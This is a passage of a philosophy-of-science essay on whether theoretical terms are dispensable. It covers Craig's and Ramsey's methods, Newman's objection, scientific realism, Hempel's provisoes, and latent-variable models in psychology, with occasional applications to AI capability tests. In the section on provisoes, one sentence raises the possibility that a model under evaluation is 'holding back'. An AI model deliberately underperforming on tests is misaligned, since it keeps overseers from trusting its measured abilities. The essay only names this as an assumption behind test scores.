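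The calculation also shows that the two theories change the probability of a burn, although they have no observational consequences beyond logical truths. This bears on the other objection. Hooker held that theories like these have no empirical content, Bohnert that no observation can confirm them, and Stegmüller that they are empirically trivial. If so, they could hardly support predictions. Observations can also favour one theory over the other. An object that smells like garlic and burns the skin has a probability of 2/5 under the first theory and 1/5 under its rival. Ten such objects, if they are independent, change the odds between the theories by a factor of 1,024. Niiniluoto's own, more general answer was that one can't accept both that a theory without observational consequences is untestable and that an untestable theory supports no inductive predictions.

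Raatikainen considers this defence conclusive. But Niiniluoto's 1972 survey of the dispute concluded that Hempel's thesis might very well be right but that Hempel's argument for it was unsatisfactory. Niiniluoto thought theoretical terms can be logically indispensable for a kind of inductive systematization that differs from Hempel's, whether one removes the terms by Craig's method or by Ramsey's. He rejected Lehrer's attempt to prove the point with probabilities, and he saw little hope in Cornman's proposal to avoid the conclusion by extending Craig's method.

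*Craig's Theorem and Scientific Instrumentalism* rejects the argument that Craig's replacement loses inductive power and argues against the replacement on grounds of explanation instead. Hannes Leitgeb defended Ramsey's method in a 2013 talk, which *The Probability of a Ramsey Sentence* (2013) discusses. He gave a probability of 1 to the Carnap sentence, which says that if some properties play the roles described in a theory, the theory is true. The theory and its Ramsey sentence then have the same probability. For the phosphorus theory, though, the Ramsey sentence is a logical truth, so all seven sentences would be certain before anyone had examined a lump, which seems unacceptable. Raatikainen objected that observations can sometimes count against a Carnap sentence, and the post's author agreed that its probability shouldn't be 1.

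Much of the disagreement depends on what a replacement may contain. If it may contain only the observational sentences that follow deductively from the theory, Scheffler and Niiniluoto are right that it can lose predictions. But the calculation with eight combinations added an assumption to the theory, that every combination has equal weight. Under the first theory, those weights assign 2/5 to smell with burn and 1/5 to each of the other three observable combinations. The figure of 2/3 follows from these four probabilities, none of which is about phosphorus. Inductive use is therefore no reason in principle to keep a theoretical term, because an opponent of theoretical terms who may keep the probabilities loses no predictions, only a convenient way of arriving at the probabilities.

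### How much the hidden property saves

The table without phosphorus has 64 entries, which must sum to 1, so 63 of them are free. *Maximum likelihood estimation of the Latent Class Model through model boundary decomposition* (2017) gives the general rule that the probabilities for n yes-or-no facts form a space of 2ⁿ − 1 dimensions.

A statistical model with one hidden two-valued property needs only 13 numbers, far fewer than the table: one for how common the property is, six for the chance of each observable fact when the property is present, and six for the chances when it is absent. Statisticians call this a latent class model. The saving grows quickly with the number of observables. With twenty, the table needs 1,048,575 numbers and the model needs 41. The counts would be the same for six pass-or-fail benchmarks as for the six facts about a lump.

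The hidden property is most useful when data are scarce. With the probabilities assumed above, about ten objects in a thousand have all five symptoms, so we can check fairly soon that such objects burn. But only about one object in 2,200 has exactly four symptoms, so we would have to examine tens of thousands of objects to estimate directly how often these burst into flame. With the hidden property, we only need to know that such an object isn't phosphorus and that objects other than phosphorus burst into flame 5 per cent of the time.

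The model can do without these numbers because it assumes that the observable facts are related only through the hidden property. This may be false, since a substance that dissolves in turpentine is quite likely to dissolve in ether too, whether or not it is phosphorus. The model would then give too much weight to the evidence from the second solvent, while a table based on enough data would be correct. The terms "point" and "line" in the mock theory of learning don't carry this risk, but they don't reduce the number of figures needed either.

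We can also state the model's assumption without the hidden property. *Tensors of Nonnegative Rank Two* (2013) proves that a table of probabilities can come from a single two-valued hidden property exactly when it meets two conditions. One, supermodularity, means roughly that the observable facts tend to occur together, once we have chosen whether to count the presence or the absence of each. In the phosphorus example, the chance of garlic smell and skin burn together, multiplied by the chance of neither, is about 0.016. This is larger than the chance of smell alone multiplied by the chance of burn alone, which is about 0.008, so the two symptoms do tend to occur together.

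The other condition concerns rank. If we divide the six facts into two groups of three, we can arrange the 64 probabilities in a grid, with a row for each of the eight combinations in one group and a column for each of the eight in the other. Every row must be a weighted sum of the same two rows, and the same must hold for every other way of dividing the facts. For one such grid, this gives 3,136 equations, many of them redundant. Someone who refuses to speak of a hidden property can therefore still state everything it implies about the observable table. In practice almost anyone would calculate with the 13 numbers, which doesn't commit them to believing that the property exists.

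For some theories, however, the saving is more than a convenience. It is a theorem, for example, that no finite set of sentences without "precedes" can replace the three sentences about an endless ordering. So economy, unlike inductive use, does survive as a matter of principle. But *On a question of Krajewski's* explains that the general guarantee that extra vocabulary will give a finite set of axioms requires a new term for a relation between at least two things. New terms for properties of single things aren't always enough. "White phosphorus" and "capability C" are terms for properties of single things, so the argument from economy for keeping them has to rest on how much they save in a particular theory.

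Mathematicians had already considered the value of theories that only make results easier to reach. Van Benthem (1982), in *The Logical Study of Science*, describes David Hilbert's view that mathematics has a concrete core of simple operations on numbers, surrounded by more abstract theories that help people find and prove results about the core more quickly. Hilbert expected the abstract theories to add no new concrete truths. Kurt Gödel proved him wrong, since set theory implies statements about numbers that the usual axioms of arithmetic don't. But this doesn't make the vocabulary of sets indispensable in Craig's sense, because a program can list the arithmetical theorems of set theory, and Craig's method then turns them into a theory about numbers alone.

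### Fruitfulness and new observations

Hempel collected several arguments that theoretical terms are useful in research. One came from the psychologists Edward Tolman and Kenneth Spence, who had replied to Hull's question that a single equation linking an animal's past conditions to its behaviour would be too complicated for anyone to think of all at once. They argued that people can discover it only by dividing it into simpler parts, with unobserved variables between them. This argument depends on the limits of human thinking, so it has less force where a computer can fit a complicated function directly to data.

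Another of Hull's reasons was that a direct law linking a rat's behaviour today to training it received a month ago makes a long-finished event the cause of the present response. Hull found this hard to believe, so he posited a "habit strength" that the training leaves behind and that still exists when the rat responds. Hempel thought this sounded somewhat metaphysical but saw a practical point in it. Theories without gaps in space or time tend to be simpler mathematically, and experience suggests that laws spanning such gaps have a narrow scope and many exceptions.

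The philosopher Richard Braithwaite, following Frank Ramsey, argued that scientists need to be able to extend theoretical terms to new cases. Suppose they define temperature as the reading of a mercury thermometer. Their laws about temperature then don't apply where mercury freezes or boils, and they have to abandon the definition to extend those laws. If they treat the mercury reading as only one sign of temperature among others, they can add a different thermometer and keep everything else. Hempel made the same point about intelligence. If psychologists define it by a test that requires reading, they have to redefine it before they can study it in very young children or animals.

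Hempel didn't accept this as proof that theoretical terms can't have observational definitions. Scientists who change a definition when their theory expands commit no logical error, and he doubted that the change would even inconvenience them. But he thought the example showed that scientists treat their observational criteria as symptoms of something, and expect to find more symptoms of it later.

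The phosphorus example shows why this expectation is useful. Suppose a chemist discovers that white phosphorus glows faintly in the dark. In the model with a hidden property, she adds two numbers, the chance of a glow in phosphorus and the chance in other things, bringing the total to 15. The model then gives the probability of a glow for every combination of the old symptoms. Someone who works only with the table has to replace 63 free numbers with 127 and needs new observations to fill them in. The table can hold everything the chemist's model implies about the glow, but it provides no basis for predicting those values before the observations are made.

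Theoretical terms are still not logically necessary, because one could form the same expectations by assuming that the new table will also meet the two conditions on supermodularity and rank. Fruitfulness is a practical reason for keeping a term, and its strength varies from case to case. Skinner thought that terms for inner states hinder research. To decide between him and Hempel on a particular term, one would have to find out which discoveries people made because they used it.

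## Ramsey sentences, realism and explanation (1929 to 1988)

Craig's method discards every sentence that contains a theoretical term. More than twenty years earlier, the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey had worked out a milder method that keeps these sentences and removes only the theoretical terms. He described it in *Theories* (1929), shortly before he died at 26, and Braithwaite included the paper in a posthumous collection, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey*.

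Ramsey's example is a person who sees blue, red or nothing at each moment, sometimes feels their eyes open or shut, and sometimes takes a step forward or backward. The theory is that there are three places in a circle. The first is always blue, the second alternates between blue and red, and the third changes colour by a rule nobody has discovered. When their eyes are open, the person sees the colour of the place they are in. The theory implies laws about the experiences alone, for example that the person never feels their eyes open twice without feeling them shut in between. Ramsey wrote out all these laws without mentioning places, and remarked that a normal mind would find the theory more manageable.

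Ramsey also asked whether one could define the places in terms of the experiences. One can if the number of experiences is finite, but the definitions are complicated and partly arbitrary. One has to stipulate a colour, say red, for the third place when nobody is looking. If someone later discovers the rule for that place, it will probably conflict with the stipulation, and the definition will have to change merely to add a law. Ramsey concluded that a theory needs no such definitions. It is enough to claim that there are some properties and relations, whatever they may be, that fit what the theory says about places and colours.

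### The Ramsey sentence of the phosphorus theory

To form a theory's Ramsey sentence, we join its axioms with "and", replace each theoretical term with a variable, and put "there is some property such that" in front. Hempel did this for his seven sentences about white phosphorus. In words, there are two properties, φ and ψ, such that:

1. Everything with φ smells like garlic, dissolves in turpentine, vegetable oils and ether, and burns the skin.
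2. Everything with ψ bursts into flame in air warmer than 30 °C.
3. Everything with φ has ψ.

If G, T, V, E and S stand for the five symptoms and F for bursting into flame, the sentence in symbols is:

∃φ ∃ψ ∀x [(φx → (Gx ∧ Tx ∧ Vx ∧ Ex ∧ Sx)) ∧ (ψx → Fx) ∧ (φx → ψx)]

The Ramsey sentence doesn't contain "white phosphorus" or "ignition temperature", but it has the same observational consequences as the original theory. Suppose a theory implies an observational sentence O, and its Ramsey sentence is true. Then some properties fit the theory's description. If we use the theoretical terms to name those properties, the theory is true, and so O is true. But O doesn't contain the theoretical terms, so its truth can't depend on what we used them to name. The Ramsey sentence therefore implies O as well. It can't imply anything that the theory doesn't, because it follows from the theory.

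Ramsey's method produces a single sentence, whereas Craig's produces infinitely many axioms. It needs a stronger logic, because its variables range over properties as well as things. The whole theory also has to stay inside one "there is". "Some property goes with a garlic smell and with burns" is a stronger claim than "some property goes with a garlic smell, and some property goes with burns", because the two properties in the second claim may be different. Ramsey compared a theory to a story that begins "Once upon a time", in which later sentences are about the same characters and make no complete claim by themselves.

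This makes everyday scientific statements awkward. Psillos's *Rudolf Carnap's 'Theoretical Concepts in Science'* (2000) gives an example from a 1959 lecture by Carnap, a report of yesterday's temperature in Santa Barbara. "There is a quantity that had such-and-such a value in Santa Barbara yesterday" doesn't identify the quantity as temperature unless we repeat the whole theory of temperature inside the sentence. We also can't translate theoretical statements one at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science* (2013) points out that a theory's Ramsey sentence may be true whether we add a statement to the theory or add its negation. In Ramsey's example, if nobody has looked at the third place today, we can add either that it is blue or that it is red.

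Carnap had presented the method in 1955 as his own idea. He learned from Hempel's essay that Ramsey had described it first, and when he looked up the passage in his copy of Ramsey's book, he found that he had underlined it.

### Too much commitment or too little

Hempel did not think Ramsey had shown how to do without hypothetical entities. The Ramsey sentence still asserts that there are properties of the kind the theory describes, which need not be observable. In Hempel's words, it avoids referring to them "only in letter", by replacing their names with Greek variables. Ramsey hadn't claimed otherwise, and Hempel considered his method perhaps the most satisfactory way to understand what a theory asserts, at least for people willing to accept that properties exist.

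In the phosphorus example, however, this commitment is trivially met. Let φ and ψ both be the property of being a round square. Nothing can have this property, so it is vacuously true that everything with it smells like garlic, burns the skin and bursts into flame. The Ramsey sentence is therefore a logical truth.

If we add to the theory that some white phosphorus exists, empty properties no longer fit. But the new Ramsey sentence is true if even a single object in the universe has all five symptoms and catches fire in warm air, because we can let φ and ψ both be the property of being that object. The sentence amounts to "something has all five symptoms and bursts into flame in warm air", and it gives no information about any other lump.

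The small theory about compute and capability C has a similar weakness. Its Ramsey sentence is that there is some property such that every model trained with more than X operations has it, and every model with it passes test B. If all models above X do pass, then having been trained with more than X operations is such a property, and so is passing test B, so we need not look inside the models to find one.

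The Cambridge mathematician Max Newman published a general version of this difficulty before Ramsey wrote his paper. Newman (1928), *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, was a reply to Bertrand Russell, who had argued that we know only the structure of the unperceived world. Newman explained structure with a group of people, some of whom know each other. If we draw a dot for each person and a line between the dots of any two who know each other, the drawing has the same structure as the group, although dots and lines are nothing like people and acquaintance.

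But in the logic that Russell used, any list of which things are related to which counts as a relation, so any collection of things has relations of every structure that its size permits. If we know only that some relation gives the world structure W, we know nothing more than that the world contains a suitable number of things.

The theory of "precedes" is an exact example of this. Its Ramsey sentence is that some relation satisfies the theory's three axioms, which is true if and only if there are infinitely many things.

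Most Ramsey sentences keep some observational terms, so they assert more than that enough things exist. But if a theory describes unobserved things only in terms that Ramsey's method replaces, its Ramsey sentence asserts only that the observable facts fit the theory and that there are enough unobserved things. So Hempel was right that the Ramsey sentence asserts the existence of unobserved properties, but that assertion is almost trivial if any collection of things counts as a property.

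### Replies to Newman

Newman considered the obvious reply, which is to count only real relations and exclude those that are merely a list of pairs. He answered with an example of four objects named a, α, β and γ. The relation "has a name from a different alphabet" joins a to each of the others and joins no other pair. It is a real relation, though a trivial one. Anyone who demands an important relation instead needs a way to compare the importance of relations when all they know is which things each one joins. Newman thought no such standard was possible, and that it would be absurd to treat importance as a basic feature of the world.

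Russell discussed the objection in a letter to Newman of 24 April 1928, which he later printed in his autobiography as an admission that Newman was right. In *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, Landini (2017) argues that the printed text is missing a "not", which changes how Russell seems to have understood the challenge.

Newman's way out was to admit that we directly understand at least one relation among unperceived events, such as being next to each other in a causal sequence. We can then make substantial claims about how that relation arranges the world. But our knowledge is then no longer only of structure, and we have to explain how we can extend an idea from our own perceptions to the inside of an atom.

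David Lewis adopted this solution in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970). He divided the vocabulary into the new terms that a theory introduces and the old terms that people already understood, rather than into theoretical and observational terms. Old terms may include "because", "it is a law that" and "is bigger than", and they keep their ordinary meaning when they apply to things nobody has seen. This also answered John Winnie, who had proved that if one set of entities fits a theory, others do too. Winnie's proof allows "is bigger than" to change its meaning for unobserved things, and Lewis saw no reason to accept that.

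A chemist who can use causal words can claim that some lumps have a property that causes them to smell like garlic and burn the skin. Being a round square doesn't qualify, because no lump has that property, and neither does being a particular lump, because that doesn't cause a smell. This is a good reply for anyone who thinks we understand causation before we have a theory of the hidden things, but it won't satisfy an empiricist who wanted to explain such talk in terms of observation. In the 1980s Lewis also came to accept that some properties are objectively more natural than others, which is close to what Newman had called absurd.

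### Defining terms by their role

Lewis used Ramsey's method to define theoretical terms. The Ramsey sentence describes a set of roles, and a theoretical term names whatever occupies its role, if exactly one set of entities fits the whole description. "White phosphorus" would then mean "the property that causes these symptoms and goes with this ignition temperature". If nothing fits, or even comes close, the term names nothing, as with "phlogiston", the term for a substance chemists once thought burning things give off.

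Lewis also held that a term names nothing if several sets of entities fit the theory. Carnap had preferred to let the terms refer to some arbitrary set that fits. As Psillos explains, Carnap wanted to leave their meaning partly open so that physicists could add more postulates later. Lewis objected that this concedes too much to people who regard a theory as a mere calculating device. He claimed only that scientists may reasonably hope a good theory has one realization, not that it couldn't have several.

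Hempel's phosphorus theory fails this test because many properties fit it, including empty ones. By Lewis's rule, "white phosphorus" as defined by those seven sentences therefore names nothing. Adding that anything with all five symptoms is white phosphorus would settle which things have the property, but it would also define the term observationally, making the term as easy to remove as "specific gravity". To get a definition that is neither empty nor observational, Lewis needs causal vocabulary. He also needs to know which of a theory's claims belong to the definition, and Papineau (1996) observes in *Theory-Dependent Terms* that nothing seems to decide this.

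Lewis said the result vindicated theoretical terms, although he conceded that one could call it an elimination, since a definition shows how to do without the word it defines. If we apply his approach to AI, "mathematical reasoning" names whatever single property of a model plays the causal role that researchers give to mathematical reasoning. Researchers would then have to investigate whether any property plays that role.

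Hempel had already distinguished removing a theoretical term from denying that what it refers to exists. He held that to assert that a theory's entities exist is to assert that the theory is true, and that we test this through its observable consequences, whether or not its terms are avoidable. The term "specific gravity" is easy to remove, for example, but bodies still have specific gravities. So removing a term, by any method, is no evidence that what it refers to doesn't exist.

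### Viruses, particles and coincidence

The dilemma assumes that theoretical terms are only for getting from some observations to others. In 1965 the American philosopher Hilary Putnam rejected this assumption. He argued that successful prediction is one aim of science, but not the only one. Scientists use terms such as "virus" and "elementary particle" because they want to talk about viruses and elementary particles, and to find out what they are like. A replacement theory that predicted every symptom of influenza without mentioning a virus would omit the thing that virologists study.

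Putnam's reply seems to assume what is in dispute to a sceptic who doubts that electrons exist. But the sceptic's view of the aim of science is also an assumption, and Hempel's dilemma includes no argument for it. Putnam's reply therefore shows that the dilemma doesn't prove theoretical terms unnecessary, though it gives the sceptic no reason to believe in any particular entity.

The Australian philosopher J. J. C. Smart tried to supply such a reason in the 1960s. If there were no electrons, and theories about them were only devices for predicting what instruments do, then cloud chambers, galvanometers and many other instruments would behave just as if electrons existed, with nothing to account for it. Smart called this a coincidence on a cosmic scale. If electrons do exist, we should expect the instruments to behave this way. Similarly, lumps that smell like garlic and dissolve in ether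 repeatedly turn out to burn the skin and catch fire. A table of frequencies lets us predict this as well as the theory does, but it leaves the pattern unexplained. Smart's argument therefore applies even to someone who has found a perfect direct predictor.

Putnam (1976) applied similar reasoning to the success of science. If electrons and DNA molecules exist, it is natural to explain the success of theories about them by supposing that the theories are partly true. We can also understand why Einstein's theory of gravity replaced Newton's, as a better account of the same thing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism and Antirealism* summarizes the realist view as holding that the success would be miraculous if such objects did not exist.

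### Van Fraassen's reply

Bas van Fraassen gave the best-known empiricist answer in *The Scientific Image* (1980). He defined scientific realism as the view that science aims at "a literally true story of what the world is like" (quoted in The Information Philosopher's *Bas van Fraassen*) and that to accept a theory is to believe it. He held instead that science aims at empirically adequate theories, meaning theories whose implications about observable things are true. He agreed with realists that a theory about electrons is literally about electrons. But he thought that one can understand the theory literally without believing it, as *Constructive Empiricism* (2023) explains.

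He argued against Smart that we can't demand a hidden cause for every regularity. If electrons explain how cloud chambers behave, we can then ask what explains the regular behavior of electrons. Either the demand never ends or we accept some regularities without explanation, in which case we could have stopped at the observable ones. He added that in quantum physics, measurements on separated particles can agree in ways that no ordinary common cause could produce. He explained the success of science by comparing theories to species. Mice run from cats because mice that didn't run have left no descendants, and our theories succeed because scientists have dropped those that failed.

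The regress shows that unexplained regularities are not absurd in general, but it doesn't show that any particular regularity lacks a hidden cause. Chemists who looked for what garlic-smelling, flammable lumps have in common did find something. The comparison with species is weaker, because it explains why the surviving theories fit results we already know but not why they should go on to predict the results of new and quite different tests.

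Although van Fraassen was an empiricist, he saw no value in Craig's theorem. Craig's method identifies what a theory implies about the observable world by checking which words a sentence contains, and van Fraassen objected that a sentence's words don't reliably show what it is about. Newton's theory implies that there is something, absolute space, that has no position or volume. "Position" and "volume" are observational terms by most standards, so Craig's procedure would keep this sentence, even though it describes something nobody could observe. Similarly, the "precedes" theory implies that "there are infinitely many things", which contains no theoretical term but which nobody could check by looking.

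Van Fraassen's alternative was to leave the theory's language as it is. A theory provides models, which are structures that might represent the world, and parts of each model represent what people could observe. The theory is empirically adequate if the observable world matches those parts of at least one model. Someone who follows him keeps every theoretical term and gives up only the belief that the unobservable parts of the model are accurate. This largely avoids the dilemma, because a person can doubt that electrons exist and still use a theory that contains the word "electron".

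### Predictions that depend on nothing interfering

Hempel's 1988 argument about provisoes, the unstated assumptions that nothing else interferes, gives another reason why theoretical terms may be indispensable. It counts against Ramsey's method as much as Craig's, because both preserve only the deductive connections that a theory already establishes between observations.

Besides the broken magnet, Hempel discussed a pair of stars orbiting each other. Given their masses, positions and velocities, an astronomer can use Newton's theory to predict their later positions. She has to assume that no other forces act on them, because Newton's laws of motion and gravitation don't rule out other forces. She can express this assumption by saying that the total force on each star equals the gravitational force from the other, but "force" is a theoretical term. Hempel described a proviso as an assumption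 of completeness. The astronomer's description of the stars must be true, and it must also include everything that affects their motion.

There is an exception when an observer can state the proviso in observational terms. The proviso is then one more observable condition, and the theory does imply that when it and the first observation hold, the second will follow, so Craig's method can keep the prediction. Some provisoes about AI tests are of this kind, for example that the answer key has no mistakes or that the prompt follows a certain format. Others are not, such as "the model is not holding back", which is a claim about what produces the score.

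Failed predictions show why it matters to be able to state a proviso. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers supposed that an unknown body was pulling on it, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. They could state this supposition in the theory's own terms, so they could calculate what it implied. The cause was less clear when Felix Ehrenhaft reported electric charges smaller than the one the physicist Robert Millikan had measured for the electron. Millikan suggested dust on the oil drops, evaporation and weak batteries, but nobody ever fully identified the source of Ehrenhaft's results. Hempel warned that scientists can't make a habit of blaming unspecified interference, because a theory defended that way would predict nothing.

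Hempel's argument also raised a problem for his earlier views. In 1958 he had remarked that a theory with no observational consequences doesn't belong to empirical science. That standard excludes his own phosphorus theory and, if he was right about provisoes, much of physics.

Hempel thought that provisoes favour realism over instrumentalism, the view that theories are only tools for prediction. A tool needs instructions for when to use it, and here the instructions are provisoes that mention magnetic fields and forces. This is a strong argument against removing the theoretical vocabulary but a weaker one for believing in the entities, because van Fraassen could agree that astronomers need the word "force" to state their assumptions without believing that forces exist.

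### What removal costs in explanation

Whether a replacement explains as much as the original theory depends on what an explanation is. Hempel held that explanation and prediction have the same logical form, and that we explain an event by deriving it, with certainty or high probability, from general laws and particular facts. Craig's replacement seems to do well on this account. For example, we can derive that a model passes test B from the fact that it was trained with more than X operations and the law that all such models pass.

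But Hempel also wanted to explain the laws themselves, as Newton's theory explains Kepler's laws. The theory with capability C lets us derive "every model trained with more than X operations passes test B" from two other sentences. In Craig's version, that generalization is already an axiom, repeated some number of times, and deriving a sentence from copies of itself explains nothing. Craig's version does even worse if explaining means identifying causes, because it no longer mentions any unobserved ones. If explaining means accounting for many facts with a few principles, Field's complaint about Craig's method applies.

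Such losses can occur on all ten accounts of explanation, and in *Craig's Theorem and Scientific Instrumentalism*, Lin concludes from them that Hempel's dilemma gives instrumentalists no support. A Ramsey sentence avoids the loss if it keeps the causal vocabulary, because it still implies that some property causes the symptoms. It therefore offers the same explanation without naming the property.

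Lin claims only that explanatory power can be lost. Hempel said that his mock theory of learning explains its generalizations about animals only in a trivial way, so nothing is lost by removing its geometry. The theory of capability C may be no better if the only reason to ascribe C to a model is that the model has enough compute or passes test B.

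## Intervening and latent variables in psychology (1959 to 2022)

When a theory puts one hidden term between one cause and one effect, a sceptic can easily replace the term with a single law linking the two. In 1959 the American psychologist Neal Miller considered cases with several causes and several effects. Experimenters can make a rat thirsty by withholding water, by feeding it dry food or by giving it salt solution. They can then measure how fast it presses a lever for water, how much it drinks, or how much bitter quinine they have to put in the water before the rat stops drinking. A psychologist who doesn't use the term "thirst" needs nine laws, one linking each treatment to each measure. Adding the term reduces the number to six, with three laws linking the treatments to thirst and three linking thirst to the measures.

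Linking m treatments directly to n measures takes m × n laws, while linking them through an intermediary such as thirst takes m + n. Hull's and Skinner's examples had one treatment and one measure, so the intermediary replaced one law with two, and Skinner had reason to call it a digression. With two of each, either method takes four laws. With ten of each, it takes 100 laws to link them directly and 20 to link them through thirst.

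### The rank-one test

Six laws can't reproduce every possible set of nine results, so the claim that everything goes through thirst may turn out to be false. Suppose that each treatment adds to thirst in proportion to its amount. An hour without water adds 1 unit, a gram of dry food adds 2, and a millilitre of salt solution adds 3. Suppose also that each unit of thirst adds 4 lever presses a minute, 1 millilitre of water drunk and 3 steps on a scale of quinine tolerated. To find the effect of a treatment on a measure, we multiply the two numbers:

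| Treatment | Lever presses per minute | Water drunk (ml) | Quinine tolerated (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour without water | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| One gram of dry food | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| One millilitre of salt solution | 12 | 3 | 9 |

Every row is a multiple of every other row. Such a table has rank one, which means that one number per row and one per column are enough to rebuild it. Any single intermediary that works by proportions produces a table of this kind.

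The first row and the first column therefore determine the rest of the table. The effect of salt solution on quinine tolerance has to be 12 × 3 / 4 = 9. If the experiment gives 2 instead, and the difference is too large to be chance, no single intermediary of this kind connects the treatments with the measures.

The six laws contain only five adjustable numbers, because the unit of thirst is arbitrary. We can double the first three numbers and halve the other three without changing the table. So five results fix the other four, and in general an intermediary yields (m − 1)(n − 1) predictions that the direct laws don't. With only one treatment or only one measure, there are no such predictions. With two of each, there is one, even though the intermediary doesn't reduce the number of laws.

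Researchers can run this test without knowing the laws beforehand, which is useful because theorists often left them unspecified. *Eating and drinking as a function of maintenance schedule* notes that Hull's 1943 theory didn't include the law connecting deprivation with drive, his general term for states such as hunger and thirst. Hull mentioned it only loosely in the accompanying text.

A weaker test drops the requirement of strict proportions and assumes only that every measure rises with thirst. Two treatments that produce the same rate of lever pressing must then also produce the same amount of drinking, and no treatment can raise one measure while lowering another. Miller knew of a case in which the corresponding claim about hunger failed. In 1950 he and two colleagues reported that rats with damage to part of the hypothalamus ate more than normal rats when food was freely available,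 but worked less hard for it and gave up sooner when it tasted of quinine. A single quantity called hunger cannot be both higher and lower in these rats than in normal rats. Someone could still defend the single quantity by supposing that the damage also affects one of the measures directly, but that supposition would need separate evidence.

A sceptic can keep these predictions by saying only that the table has rank one, as with the conditions on the phosphorus table. Smart's objection then applies, because the sceptic has no explanation of why such different treatments fit one pattern.

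### When data favour an intermediary

The American philosopher Elliott Sober proposed another test in *Black box inference* (1998), intended as an empirical way to choose between models with and without variables between the observed causes and effects. He applied it to a conditioning experiment in which animals extended a learned response, and to the question of whether chimpanzees understand what others see or know.

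If we observe only one response, we can't tell from the data whether a latent state such as thirst produces it. Suppose that half of a group of rats drink after twelve hours without water. Perhaps deprivation makes each rat drink with probability 0.5, or perhaps it makes half of them thirsty and the thirsty ones drink. We would expect the same frequency of drinking either way.

With two responses, the two models can give different results. Suppose that deprivation makes half the rats thirsty, and that the chance of drinking and the chance of pressing the lever are each 0.9 for a thirsty rat and 0.1 for any other rat. Half the rats drink and half press the lever, as before, but 41 per cent do both (0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.41). If deprivation acted on each response separately, only 25 per cent would do both. An intermediary can leave a correlation between the effects even among animals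 treated identically.

This test works only if the links are inexact. If twelve hours without water always produced the same degree of thirst, as Hull's exact laws imply, all the rats would be equally thirsty and the extra correlation would vanish. The rank-one test would still work, because it compares different treatments. A correlation among equally deprived rats also need not come from thirst. Some rats may be more active than others, or pressing the lever may make a rat more likely to drink.

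Sober suggested testing chimpanzees on two tasks. If the animals represent what others see, success on one task should be correlated with success on the other. *Snipping or Editing?* points out that the rival explanation, on which chimpanzees only read behaviour, also has an intervening variable. Both explanations therefore put something between stimulus and response, and the experiment is about whether to add another common cause.

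Real data contain noise, and a model with more adjustable numbers always fits them at least as well as a simpler version of the same model. Sober, in *Parsimony and Models of Animal Minds*, recommends a criterion that the Japanese statistician Hirotugu Akaike developed for this problem. Akaike proved that, under fairly general assumptions, one can estimate how well a model will predict new data by taking the logarithm of the probability that its best-fitting version gives the old data, and subtracting the number of adjustable parameters, k:

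score = log P(data | best-fitting version of the model) − k

Sober's example has four groups of 1,000 people. Lung cancer affects 50 of those who smoke and were exposed to asbestos, 30 of those who only smoke, 20 of those exposed only to asbestos, and 3 of the rest. A model with four parameters, including one for an interaction between the two causes, fits these figures perfectly. Dropping the interaction lowers the log-likelihood by only about 0.05 and the penalty by 1, so the simpler model scores better. Dropping asbestos as well lowers the log-likelihood by almost 10 in total and the penalty by only 2, so the model should keep asbestos.

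The same calculation applies to Miller's rats. The nine direct laws have nine adjustable numbers, and the thirst theory has five. The direct laws score better only if they raise the logarithm of the data's probability by more than 4, which means making the data more than about 55 times as probable as the thirst theory does. Otherwise, we should expect the thirst theory, with its theoretical term, to predict better.

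This reverses Hull's question, because the direct connection may predict worse when data are limited. Better prediction would not show that thirst is real, however. As Sober stresses, Akaike's criterion estimates predictive accuracy rather than truth, and a model known to be false can be expected to predict better than a true one.

### A hidden variable for any set of answers

Unlike Miller's experimenters, who controlled the causes, psychologists who give tests and questionnaires usually observe only the effects and have to infer the causes from how the answers correlate. *Guest Editors' Introduction to the Special Issue "Network Psychometrics in Action"* (Marsman and Rhemtulla, 2022) traces this practice to Charles Spearman, who reported in 1904 that people's scores on different cognitive tests all correlate positively. He explained this by general intelligence, a stable trait that influences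 every score but that nobody observes directly. Later psychologists divided the trait into several abilities or arranged abilities in a hierarchy, but they kept the idea of an underlying trait for almost a century.

Most models of this kind assume local independence, meaning that among people with the same value of the latent variable, the answers are independent, just as the symptoms were among objects that aren't phosphorus. Suppes and Zanotti (1981), in *When Are Probabilistic Explanations Possible?*, proved that one can always find such a variable for yes-or-no answers, so finding one is not by itself evidence that it exists.

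Their theorem concerns any finite number of two-valued observables, X₁ to Xₙ. These are conditionally independent given some hidden variable λ if and only if they have a joint distribution, which assigns a probability to every combination of their values.

One direction is easy to prove. If such a λ exists, we can multiply the separate probabilities for each value of λ and average the products over λ to get a probability for every combination.

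For the other direction, let λ be the whole pattern of answers. Suppose a quarter of people say yes to all three of a set of questions, a quarter say no to all three, and one person in twelve gives each of the six mixed patterns. Then λ has eight values, one for each pattern, with the same probabilities. If λ is "yes, yes, no", the first two answers are yes and the third is no, each with probability 1. The probability of that pattern is 1 × 1 × 1 = 1, and every other pattern has probability 0 because at least one factor is 0. So the answers are independent given λ, and the same construction works for any number of questions.

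Nobody would call this λ a trait, since it only repeats the answers. Suppes and Zanotti acknowledged that its artificial character severely limits its scientific interest. But its existence still shows that "some hidden variable explains these correlations" is an empty claim about a questionnaire, much as Newman found it empty to say that some relation gives the world a certain structure.

The requirement of a joint distribution can fail when nobody can observe all the quantities together. For example, no joint distribution allows three two-valued quantities to each always differ from the other two. The quantum measurements that van Fraassen cited also lack a joint distribution, so no ordinary common cause could produce their results. But when the same people answer every question, the table of their answers is already a joint distribution, so the requirement is met.

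The claim gains content when we restrict λ. If λ has to affect the answers to two questions in exactly the same way, for instance, it can exist only if the answers don't correlate negatively. A single two-valued property behind many observables has to meet the much stricter conditions that applied to white phosphorus. A model with one latent trait and a simple curve relating it to each answer can also fail to fit the data, so its success is some evidence of a pattern, but it doesn't establish what produces the pattern.

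### A network that fits like a trait

Some psychologists think that symptoms or skills correlate because they influence one another. Epskamp, Maris and colleagues (2016), in *Network Psychometrics*, give depression as an example. Poor sleep may cause a loss of energy, which may lower self-esteem. Low self-esteem may lead to brooding, which makes sleep worse. "Depression" would then be a name for a cluster of symptoms that sustain each other, rather than for their common cause. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* extends this idea to cognitive abilities, which may correlate because they interact, without general intelligence as a common cause.

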